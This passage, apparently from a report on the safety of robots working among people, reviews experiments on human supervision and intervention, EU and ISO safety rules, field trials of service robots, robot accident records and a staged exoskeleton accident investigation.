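With four equally weighted guesses, N is 4. If one guess has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, N drops to about 1.9, a sign that the guesses may no longer represent the robot's position well. When N fell below a threshold, the robot stopped and asked the operator to confirm or correct its position.

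Without an operator's help, the program produced a usable map in 31 of 54 runs. With help, every map was usable, and mapping took 35% to 50% less time. Sidaoui and colleagues ran far fewer tests with help, but they used the settings that had produced the worst maps without it. The operator had to change the robot's position in only 9.5% of the requests, so most interruptions led to no change. A lower threshold would reduce these interruptions, but the robot might miss some real errors.

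Even a perfect threshold would miss some errors. The robot's laser scanned at a single height, so a tabletop above the beam was missing from the map even when the robot's position estimate had high confidence. An operator wearing a headset that projected the map onto the room could see that the tabletop was missing and draw the table in by hand.

The second application was a jigsaw program, with no robot involved. It assembled images from 432 square pieces and asked a person for approval before joining pieces with little texture, which it often mismatched. The person could also remove misplaced pieces at any time. Together, the person and the program put 96.5% of the pieces in the right place, compared with 88.5% for an earlier program whose methods the new one used. In four further tests, the person could only answer the program's requests. The results were worse because pieces with plenty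 of texture can also end up in the wrong place, and the person could no longer remove them.

JISA also requires designers to decide what happens if nobody answers. The mapping robot waited for an answer about its position, because an error there would affect the whole map. The jigsaw program went ahead after a time limit, because the person could still undo a wrong match. It makes sense for a robot near people to wait too if a mistake would be irreversible, provided that it can do so in a safe state. By this standard, DREAM's robot should probably have waited for approval before any action that could upset a child.

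These experiments provide little evidence about ordinary users. Sidaoui and colleagues assumed a supervisor who is always available, understands the system and gives good answers, and left tests with a group of users for future work. They also did not measure how much interruptions burden the supervisor, which matters most when one person looks after several robots.

### Predicting when a supervisor will step in

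A person supervising several robots may help one that was about to avoid an obstacle by itself, and meanwhile overlook another. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tried to reduce such needless interventions by predicting when a person will step in.

A robot's safe set contains every state (for example, a combination of position and heading) from which it can still avoid all obstacles. The supervisor's safe set contains the states the supervisor judges safe. It is smaller than the robot's if the supervisor underestimates the robot's agility or wants an extra margin.

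The simulated robots in the study moved at 3 units per second and could turn at up to 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, so their tightest turn had a radius of 3 units. Ignoring its own size, such a robot could drive straight at a long wall and still avoid it by starting to turn 3 units away. A supervisor who thought the robot could turn at only 0.75 radians per second would expect it to need 4 units. The supervisor would therefore step in when the robot was between 4 and 3 units from the wall, even though it could still turn away in time.

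To estimate each person's safe set, McPherson and colleagues showed them a robot driving towards an obstacle and recorded where they intervened. For each of several possible turning rates, a program calculated how close to danger the robot would have been at those points. It then chose the turning rate that made these values most alike, on the assumption that a person intervenes at a roughly constant level of danger. The robots used the result to turn away before they reached that level. If they always do this, a robot that keeps going has probably failed to detect the obstacle, so the supervisor has a good reason to intervene.

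The comparison used results from eleven people. They supervised robots that had a 20% chance of missing an obstacle. To prevent a crash, a supervisor could remove the obstacle, but lost half as many points for this as for a crash. A removal counted as needless if the robots nearby had detected the obstacle.

| | Standard robots | Robots fitted to the supervisor | Uniformly cautious robots |
|---|---|---|---|
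| Needless interventions per trial | 12.54 | 7.31 | 4.68 |
| Predicted share of the standard number | 100% | 55% | 29% |
| Observed share | 100% | 58% | 37% |

The fitted robots caused significantly fewer needless interventions than the standard ones, and the reduction was close to the prediction. However, the cautious robots, which kept far from every obstacle, did at least as well without any data about the supervisor. The fitted robots took shorter detours than the cautious ones for nine of the eleven people. People did not trust the fitted robots significantly more than the standard ones, or prefer them to the cautious ones. Keeping far from every obstacle is the simpler solution where short routes matter little.

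The experiment shows that a robot can reduce its supervisor's unnecessary work, but not that the supervisor then catches more real failures, because McPherson and colleagues do not compare the number of crashes with each kind of robot. A supervisor who rarely has to act might even watch less closely, and a short game would not reveal this.

### Operators at a distance

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person watched the same four recorded runs, in which the robot eventually failed to make progress, and could intervene once per run by giving it a point to drive to. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who tended to wait until closer to the planned failure. According to the paper, the experienced operators were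 familiar with the robot's behaviour and gave it more time to solve problems by itself.

This patience avoids needless interventions in a tunnel, but it could be dangerous in a home, where an operator who has seen an arm correct itself a hundred times might wait to see whether it will do so again near someone's face. The study compared different people, with only five in the most experienced group, so it can't show that experience itself makes an operator more patient.

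Distance also adds delay. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 1 second to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to return. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 70 centimetres before it began to brake. A remote operator usually has too little time to prevent a collision, but has enough to decide whether a robot should enter a bedroom.

In a home, supervision also conflicts with privacy. An operator who watches for problems needs a continuous view of the residents, including at moments they would rather keep private. If the robot sent video only when it asked for help, residents would have more privacy and one operator could serve many homes, but the robot would not ask about errors it cannot detect, like the table missing from the map. Blurring people's faces also gives them more privacy, but it can hide the fear or discomfort that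 the operator should respond to. A stop button lets residents intervene without an operator constantly watching them, as long as they are willing to press it.

### People who go along with a faulty robot

In a 2015 experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues, people visited a house with a robot that either worked properly or made obvious errors. The robot then made odd requests, such as throwing away someone else's unopened letters or pouring orange juice into a pot plant. People considered the faulty robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but its errors made little difference to whether they did what it asked. The kind of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone.

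A 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech made the stakes seem higher by simulating a fire. A robot first guided 26 people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. When the researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke, all 26 followed the robot.

Both experiments are evidence against designs that rely on users to stop a robot once it seems unreliable, since people saw the robot's errors and still went along with it. But neither experiment tested whether people would press a stop button, and participants may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. In Giuliani and colleagues' videos, too, people often turned to the experimenter when a robot had a technical failure.

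McPherson and colleagues' participants, by contrast, intervened too often. They were explicitly told to supervise, and they lost points for every crash. Visitors to an unfamiliar house have no such role and may feel that stopping someone else's robot would be rude. Telling people clearly that they may stop the robot and letting them practise could therefore help, but these experiments did not test this.

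### A person as the last safeguard

The best argument for keeping a person as the last safeguard is that people can respond to problems nobody foresaw. Hazard analyses miss some hazards, and proofs cover only the rules that someone wrote. A therapist may recognise that a quiet child is distressed, even if no rule mentions quietness as a sign of distress. The jigsaw tests give some direct evidence for this, since the person corrected errors that the program had never prompted them to check.

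But that person was attentive and knew the program well. The experiments also made it easy to stay alert, because McPherson and colleagues' robots missed one obstacle in five and all of Jiang and colleagues' recordings contained a failure. A good home robot might need someone to intervene only once a month, and none of these experiments tested whether people keep watching when failures are that rare. A last safeguard also has to act after everything else has failed, when there may be only a fraction of a second left.

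For physical dangers, the lack of time to react seems to matter most, so an automatic monitor should be able to stop the robot without waiting for a person. People are still much better judges of privacy, distress and consent than the available sensors, and there is often time to ask them. A robot could therefore wait for a supervisor's approval before it enters a bedroom, since a distracted supervisor would only delay it a little. A safety monitor would still limit the robot's speed whatever the supervisor decides.

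## What standards and law require

A manufacturer that relies on a safety monitor to limit a robot's speed near people needs evidence that the monitor works. Standards describe how to produce this evidence, and laws make some of it compulsory. Standards are voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has officially listed) counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers.

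### What a certifier accepts as evidence

Certifiers assess safety functions one at a time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. "When a person comes within the protective separation distance, the arm stops within 0.15 seconds" is specific enough to test, unlike "The robot is safe around people." The regulation also requires the manufacturer to plan for faults, so that if a component of a person detector fails, the moving parts stop or stay at rest.

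The function then needs a reliability level, which depends on how badly someone could be hurt if it failed, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, defines five levels, from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

This limit applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. Suppose the scanner has 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours, the controller 0.1 and the brakes 0.4. The total is 0.8, which is within level d. If the function also depended on a second device with a rate of 0.3, the total would be 1.1, which exceeds the limit.

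Trial runs alone could hardly demonstrate such a low rate. At the 95% confidence level, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years with one robot. Certifiers therefore rely on failure data for components, analysis of the design, and tests with deliberate faults. Engineers might unplug the scanner, or move a dummy into the danger zone while the arm carries its heaviest load at full speed. They have to test sensors, logic and brakes together because their delays add up. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, includes a mandatory annex on measuring stopping times and distances. A proof like Rashid's for LeanSafeHRC could be strong evidence for the logic, but not for the sensors or brakes.

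ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" in the 2025 edition because engineers can validate only a whole application as collaborative. Certifying the arm therefore does not certify the workplace that uses it. The same arm might pass with a soft gripper but fail with a knife.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

A protective stop halts the robot to safeguard people, usually because a sensor has detected someone too close. The program keeps its place in the task so that the robot can resume. A person triggers an emergency stop, typically with a red button, when danger is present or imminent.

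The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. It must stay engaged until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. It must supplement other safeguards rather than replace them, so a manufacturer cannot leave out a person detector just because users have a stop button. This last requirement is sensible because people in experiments readily went along with faulty robots.

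After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The supervisor for the welding cell could therefore resume work once the operator has left, if it detects the departure reliably.

Stops also differ in what happens to the power. Engineers use three categories:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
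- Category 2 brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Emergency stops are category 0 or 1. A protective stop can leave the power on, but the control system must then check that the robot stays still.

Stopping a robot mid-action can be dangerous, so Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers define approved ways to end each action, then test the robot by withdrawing its permission to act at random points and comparing what it does with the plan. For the coffee robot, these tests would need to include moments when the person and the gripper are both holding the cup.

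### Which texts apply in December 2026

ISO 10218 applies only in workplaces that exclude the public. ISO's scope summary, *Robotics* (2025), lists medical, healthcare, service and household robots among the exclusions, so the standard does not cover MammoBot or a robot that serves coffee at home. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the new edition is the first major revision since 2011 and divides robots into two classes with different reliability requirements.

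ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, including mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Medical robots come under separate standards and laws.

| Text | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | 2025 edition published |
| ISO 13482 | Personal-care robots | First published in 2014 |
| EU Machinery Directive | Machines sold in the EU | Applies until 19 January 2027 |
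| EU Machinery Regulation | Replaces the directive | Main rules apply from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Uses on the act's own list, such as emotion recognition | High-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in products | AI in products under other EU safety laws | High-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, but not directly to machinery |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. People must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

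However, this duty does not yet apply to a robot's safety functions, and it will not apply to them directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts AI in machinery from most of the act's high-risk rules. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should then need one conformity assessment instead of two, but that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

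Missing standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management.

### Remote supervision in the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can carry out their essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must work in a protected enclosed zone, detect nearby people and obstacles, or both.

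Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function, through which a person receives information and alerts from a distance. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The supervisor may use the function only to start or stop the machine or to move it to a safe position and state. These actions do not include correcting a robot's estimate of its own position, as the operator in the JISA experiment did, so a manufacturer would have to provide that through a separate function.

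The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. The supervisory function may allow actions only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. Read literally, this would disable even the remote stop when the video fails. Losing the remote stop is less dangerous than it would be if the supervisor were the last safeguard, because the regulation requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions whatever the supervisor orders.

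Another provision tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. Having someone watch a nearly faultless robot all day would fit badly with this, so alerts and requests for help seem a better basis for remote supervision.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When a robot arm on a fixed base loses power, brakes can hold its joints. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall because it needs constant small movements to keep its balance. If a 1.7-metre robot tipped over like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second, and it could hit anyone within 1.7 metres. A real robot's knees would probably buckle, which might shorten its reach but also make the fall harder to predict.

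A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so a robot that needs power to balance can fall and cause the injury the stop is supposed to prevent. Leaving the power on avoids an immediate fall, but the robot then depends on its balance controller, which is complex software of the kind whose failures an independent stop is meant to guard against. A posture that is stable without power is a better safe state, although the robot needs time and power to reach it.

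Agility Robotics, an American company, presented a humanoid robot called Digit 5 in September 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by moving out of the way, stopping or lowering itself to a seated position. The company's technology chief said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects.

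Sitting down solves the balance problem only if the robot starts early enough. If sitting down took 2 seconds, a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second would come 3.2 metres closer before it finished. The robot would also have to keep hold of its load, which can weigh up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms), and avoid blocking an exit. A promotional video shows Digit 5 lowering itself as someone comes round a corner, but a video cannot show how often the robot detects people too late.

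The Machinery Regulation allows this solution, since an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary. But it requires that a power failure cause no hazard, and a robot whose battery fails may be unable to sit down. Designers could add a reserve battery or joints that give way slowly. If current technology cannot fully meet a requirement, the regulation obliges manufacturers to come as close as possible to meeting it.

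No published ISO standard deals specifically with self-balancing robots in industry. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial settings. An ISO committee is now reviewing a draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. The draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in someone's home.

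### The dispute over learned components

Digit 5 uses AI to detect people, but some safety specialists would keep AI out of safety functions. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues that the safety system should be independent of the AI that steers the robot.

One reason is that engineers know how a relay or a laser scanner typically fails, but cannot list the scenes in which a neural network will fail to detect a person. The required reliability is also very high. If people approach a robot ten times an hour and its detector misses one approach in 10,000, it misses someone once every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times the maximum rate of dangerous failures at level d. The comparison is imperfect, because level d mainly concerns faults in the equipment, and most missed approaches would injure nobody. But a person the detector misses is as unprotected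 when every component works as when one has failed. Retraining the network could also change its errors, so earlier test results might no longer apply.

Conventional sensors cannot recognise many hazards, which is the argument for using learned components. The laser scanners at the base of Sterela's runway robot could not distinguish a lamp from a person, and no distance sensor can detect that the object in a gripper is a knife or that the person reaching for it is a child. Without learned components, a robot either has no automatic safeguard against such hazards or has to stop for everything.

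Much of the disagreement depends on what happens when the learned component is wrong. If it can only add restrictions, such as slowing the arm near a child, failing to detect the child leaves the robot as safe as it was with the conventional monitor alone. A mistake can injure someone if the component can lift restrictions, for instance by letting the robot continue because it classified the object ahead as a lamp. Adding restrictions therefore requires much less evidence. However, a handover robot or a humanoid among people may need to lift some restrictions to be useful, and the sceptics seem right to demand proof that doing so is safe.

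The Machinery Regulation permits learned safety functions but puts those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" in its strictest category. A third party must assess them, while manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves (Mondaq, *New Machinery Regulation*, 2023). The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so the list does not settle whether the category covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and never changes.

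Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and space, and manufacturers must enable them to record safety-related decisions and keep those records for a year. No machine may change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard. Stiber and colleagues' system, which relies less on a person's face after a false alarm, could therefore adjust its questions this way, but it could not adjust a stop that someone's safety depends on.

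### Social requirements

The Machinery Regulation sets social as well as safety requirements. Designers must reduce psychological stress and, where relevant, make autonomous machines respond appropriately to people through words, gestures or facial expressions. Such machines must also communicate what they are going to do and why.

These duties are binding, but the regulation sets no threshold for stress and no test for whether a response is appropriate. The duty to communicate also covers only communication with operators, the people who install, run, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so it may not cover a customer whom a robot serves. A separate provision on stress from interacting with machines is not restricted to operators, but it is just as general. The regulation also excludes some household appliances covered by other EU laws, and these could include some home robots.

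BS 8611, which BSI published in 2016 and revised in 2023, directly addresses ethical hazards such as deception. It advises designers to identify these hazards and reduce their risks, as they would with physical hazards. But it is a guide, so it makes recommendations and an assessor cannot certify a robot against it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards, ethics and social effects.

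The law can also restrict how a supervisor detects distress. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI in workplaces and schools that infers people's emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A factory robot might need to qualify for the safety exception to monitor workers' faces for frustration, but it can ask workers how they feel without falling under the ban.

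It makes sense to leave some social requirements as guidance, because a fixed limit, such as a maximum number of reminders per day, would be a guess. Others are specific enough to test. For example, an assessor could have people refuse a robot's offer of coffee in a hundred different ways, including by turning away or saying nothing, and count how often the robot keeps offering it.

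## Field use and accident records

Once a robot is in use, people do things that no test included, such as pressing the emergency button to see what happens. The most detailed records come from researchers who monitored their own robots for weeks or years. These records contain many breakdowns but hardly any injuries.

### Museum robots that paged for help

Nourbakhsh (2002), in the workshop volume *Robots in Exhibitions*, describes three guide robots that worked in Pittsburgh museums from 1998 on. Chips gave tours among dinosaur skeletons, Sweetlips among stuffed animals, and Joe Historybot in the entrance hall of a history museum. Together they worked for more than 2,500 days and travelled over 840 kilometres, with nobody watching them full time. *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke, 2003) reports a combined total of more than seven years of operation for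 these three robots and a fourth.

The robots used a very simple program to avoid collisions. It based each movement on the latest ultrasonic distance readings and limited how far the robot could stray from its route. It stored no map or earlier readings, so the engineers could easily work out why a robot had done something. Ultrasonic sensors are inaccurate at close range, and a robot sometimes got stuck beside a wall, though less than once a week. Nourbakhsh considered this acceptable in exchange for cautious movement.

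The robot also ran a second set of checks, for breakdowns. After each task, it tested whether the task had worked and, if not, reset the device concerned and tried again. For example, if the battery voltage did not rise after the robot had plugged itself in, it backed out and plugged itself in again. The second attempt often succeeded because small differences in the surroundings changed the outcome. The robot could also page a person for help. At first, Chips did this as soon as anything failed. The retries greatly reduced the failure rate.

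The museum robots ran for an average of 72 to 216 hours between failures. Rescue and military robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours in studies that Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) cite, but rubble is much harder on a robot than a museum floor. After the first two years, the museum robots detected nearly all their own failures, such as a worn-out tyre or a burnt-out bulb. They had no comparable check for social failures, so the team had to learn in other ways that long film clips drove visitors away.

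Nourbakhsh mentions no injuries. Even if there were none in 2,500 days, the true rate could be as high as one injury in about 830 days, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 such robots would injure more than one person a day.

The robots were out of service by April 2002, for reasons unrelated to safety. The director who had championed them at the natural history museum had left, and keeping them running cost the museum more than $10,000 a year in labour and parts.

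### A security guard robot and its helpers

In 2022, a robot in a guard's uniform managed the queue for a train ride at a Japanese children's event. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robot served 2,486 visitors over ten days. It showed newcomers to the end of the queue and admonished people who stood in the wrong place or did not move up.

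Operators and event staff supervised the trial, so it did not depend on visitors to report errors. An operator in another room answered the robot's requests for help and corrected its position on the map. A safety operator stood a few metres away with a remote stop for situations such as children running at the robot. Event staff stepped in when there were problems with the queue.

The robot worked without the operator's help for 97.1% of its nearly 26 hours of service. However, it asked for help 265 times, or once every 5.8 minutes, and the operator was on standby throughout. Each request took about 10 seconds on average. At that rate, ten robots would keep one operator busy only about 30% of the time, but the operator would have little chance of noticing errors that the robots did not report.

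The robot could admonish someone only with the operator's approval. It flagged suspected misbehaviour 101 times, and the operator rejected 39 of these cases as false. Without this step, almost four in ten admonishments would have gone to people who had done nothing wrong. In one case, the operator still approved an admonishment by mistake and realised that the visitors were innocent only after the robot had approached and admonished them.

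Edirisinghe and colleagues counted four service failures, lasting 3.3 minutes in total. But they defined a failure as a problem that made event staff intervene, so any problem the staff overlooked would not count. The robot failed to usher 65 visitors, and one staff member said it was hard to watch the queue while looking after people inside the attraction. The low failure rate therefore depends partly on how attentive the staff were. The published statistics also omit how often the safety operator stopped the robot, so they do not show how safe it would have been without that person.

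### Reactions to a coffee robot

Laboratory experiments with the pipe-handing robot and the Furhat head gave conflicting results on whether people's reactions reveal a robot's errors. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, studied the question in a university hallway, where a robot arm made coffee for passers-by for about three weeks. They analysed 39 orders, 13 of them placed by groups, involving 49 people in total. Some of the robot's errors were planned, such as failing to put a cup under the machine, and others were accidental.

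People reacted visibly or audibly to 42 of the 43 errors, which is much more encouraging than the results with Furhat. But a detector has to infer errors from reactions, and many of the same reactions occurred when nothing was wrong.

| Behaviour | In response to an error (share of 43 errors) | At other times (share of 39 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
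| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because an order lasted over five minutes and left more time to smile than a single error did. Still, a smile is weak evidence of whether the robot has made an error. Grimaces and shocked expressions are better evidence, but each followed fewer than a quarter of the errors.

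The first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after a person could have recognised the error. The delays varied widely, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. The earlier laboratory system ignored facial reactions that came more than three seconds after the robot stopped moving. That limit could exclude many reactions in a hallway where people look at their phones. A longer limit would include more of them, but also more smiles meant for friends or prompted by phone messages.

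People also reacted differently in groups. Groups said something informative about 96% of errors, compared with 15% for people on their own, but they also spoke about 40 times as many irrelevant sentences per minute. Some returning customers reacted because an earlier error did not happen again, and a detector could easily mistake "oh it worked this time" for a sign of trouble. Developers who train a detector on one attentive person in a laboratory would therefore need to test it again with groups, distracted people and regular customers. Even the hallway study covers only people who chose to approach a new robot, and someone filmed the robot in 44% of the orders.

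The most important result for physical safety is that people tried to help after 44% of the errors, for instance by placing a cup themselves. The robot had no barrier around it. When a camera program detected a hand in the work area, it paused the arm and asked the person to move the hand away, then let the arm resume once the hand was gone. The program relies on the camera seeing at least one hand of anyone who reaches in. Because people reach towards the arm after errors, the monitor matters most when the robot is already malfunctioning, and a test with a robot that makes no errors would miss this problem. The study's findings do not include how often the monitor paused the arm or failed to.

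### Deaths and injuries

Robert Williams, who died in January 1979, is believed to be the first person killed by an industrial robot (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020, *Robot Accident Investigation*). He had climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan to fetch parts when a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind. His family sued the manufacturer over missing safeguards, including an alarm to warn of the approaching vehicle, and a jury awarded them $10 million. In this report's terms, the robot had no supervisor, because nothing detected a person in the rack and stopped the vehicle.

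US counts of workplace robot accidents disagree. Winfield and colleagues searched the US workplace safety regulator's accident records from 1984 on for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, more than twice as many in a shorter period. In 2023, Larry Layne of NIOSH published a count of only 41 deaths for 1992 to 2017. In most of those 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

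The regulator's records also seem to miss most nonfatal accidents. In a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006, 3 were fatal. If the same proportion held in the United States, there would have been about 240 severe accidents for the 29 deaths, rather than the 43 recorded.

In the Finnish study, most of the workers were inside the robot's working area when it moved unexpectedly. Inadequate safeguards were a common cause, and many accidents happened while someone was dealing with a fault. Only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic operation, so a supervisor that protects people only in normal operation would not have prevented most of them. Winfield and colleagues' summary does not show in how many cases a safeguard was missing, switched off or too slow.

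Surgical robots are an exception in that the number of operations is known. From 2000 to 2013, American authorities received reports of 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths during more than 1.75 million procedures. That is about one reported death per 12,000 procedures, although a report does not prove that the robot caused the death. A surgeon controlled these robots' movements, which is the strongest form of human supervision.

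Accident records are much sparser for robots used among the public. Winfield and colleagues knew of only one accident in which a shopping-mall security robot bruised a child's leg, and only because a newspaper had reported it. The robot had sensors for avoiding people. The family and the manufacturer disagreed about what happened, and the public record does not show whether the robot failed to detect the child, reacted too slowly or stopped as designed.

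*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) collected 126 events involving humanoids from 48 research publications, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. Two coders agreed closely on the warning signs in each event. But companies choose which demonstrations to publish, and dramatic videos spread further than dull ones, so the collection cannot show how often such events occur.

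The supervisor's role is equally unclear in individual cases from 2025. In a video that circulated in May, a Unitree H1 humanoid suspended from a small crane thrashes its arms and legs while the people beside it back away. The video does not show whether a monitor for excessive joint speed was absent, switched off or too slow. In November, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, alleged in a lawsuit that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The company rejected the allegations. Settling such questions would require the robot's internal data.

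### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders for accident investigation. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes an equivalent for robots that interact with people, and a draft standard for its contents. The recorder can be a separate device or a program. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

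It stores three kinds of record:

- One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it.
- Another gives the number of stored entries and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- The rest contain data from operation, such as commands to the motors, their actual positions, sensor readings, battery level, sound, camera images, and the robot's decisions with reasons.

Comparing the commands with the actual positions can help investigators distinguish a bad decision from a motor that failed to carry out a good one. However, the draft makes nearly all the operational data optional, including the decisions, so a manufacturer could comply by recording little more than a series of timestamps. The draft also has no dedicated field for a supervisor's interventions, although a manufacturer could record these in the decision field or define a new one.

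When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. If it had room for 10,000 entries and wrote one per second, it would cover less than three hours. If a home robot knocked someone over in the morning and kept running until a neighbour found them in the evening, the entries about the fall would be gone. Designers could prevent this by having the recorder lock the relevant entries after a collision or an emergency stop.

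The entries also have to be frequent enough. A robot arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels half a metre between entries one second apart. Such a record could show that a monitor stopped the arm, but not whether the monitor reacted within a tenth of a second.

### The fall in the warehouse

Accident investigators try to find out what happened, why, and what to change. Winfield and colleagues stress that the purpose is to prevent further accidents. Investigators in fields such as aviation therefore keep their work separate from any effort to punish people, so that witnesses can speak more openly. To try out such investigations with robots, researchers in the British project RoboTIPS staged accidents with volunteers, including one in 2022 with a Pepper care robot.

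*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later simulated accident in a laboratory fitted out as a warehouse. A volunteer playing a worker wore a powered exoskeleton, a robot strapped to the arms to help with lifting. Only this volunteer knew the whole plot. The other witnesses knew their own roles, and the two investigators knew only what type of robot was involved.

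In the story, Paul quarrels with Mike, the colleague who supervises the lifting, and Mike falls, hurts his back and goes home. Paul's manager advises a break, but Paul carries on without waiting for a replacement supervisor. While Paul is lifting a box, the exoskeleton loses power and stiffens. The box hits Paul in the face, and a colleague finds Paul unconscious on the floor. The paramedic cannot move the injured arm and needs time to remove the exoskeleton.

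The investigators interviewed everyone, including a manufacturer's representative, and then examined the recorder. They soon realised they had to explain two accidents.

For Mike's fall, the recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time of the quarrel, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike. But the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion because an unplanned fault had kept the recorder from capturing Paul's muscle signals.

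The witnesses disagreed about Paul's accident. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while the manager thought Paul had been upset and had made a wrong movement. The recorder showed every value dropping to zero at the moment of the accident, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed, which was the cause the organisers had planned. Without the recorder, the investigators could easily have accepted the manager's explanation and blamed Paul for a fault in the machine.

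The zeros were less conclusive because a broken recorder could also produce them. The team later recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

Two supervisory safeguards failed in this story. Paul bypassed the human supervisor by working alone. The exoskeleton had no fail-safe for a power cut, so it froze under load, which is unsafe for someone holding a box overhead. The investigators recommended that a manager's instruction to stop or wait should be binding, and that a power failure should never freeze the exoskeleton under load. They also recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

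The exercise shows that people without expertise in exoskeletons can use a recorder to find a planned fault, but the fault was a power cut, which is easy to find. The investigators had trouble interpreting the data on muscle signals and control, and a wrong decision by a learned program would probably be much harder to trace. Afterwards, they also disagreed with their own choice to interview the witnesses before reading the data. Reading the data first would have led to better questions, but it might also have fixed their attention on a log that records only part of what happened.

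### Harm and near misses outside the records

Accident records cover injuries far better than fear or humiliation. One member of the event staff said that many children had been scared of the queue robot and had cried. One of the six admonished visitors the researchers interviewed had found the robot scary. These reactions do not count as service failures, and an injury database would not record them. They are known only because the researchers asked, and the researchers did not interview any children.

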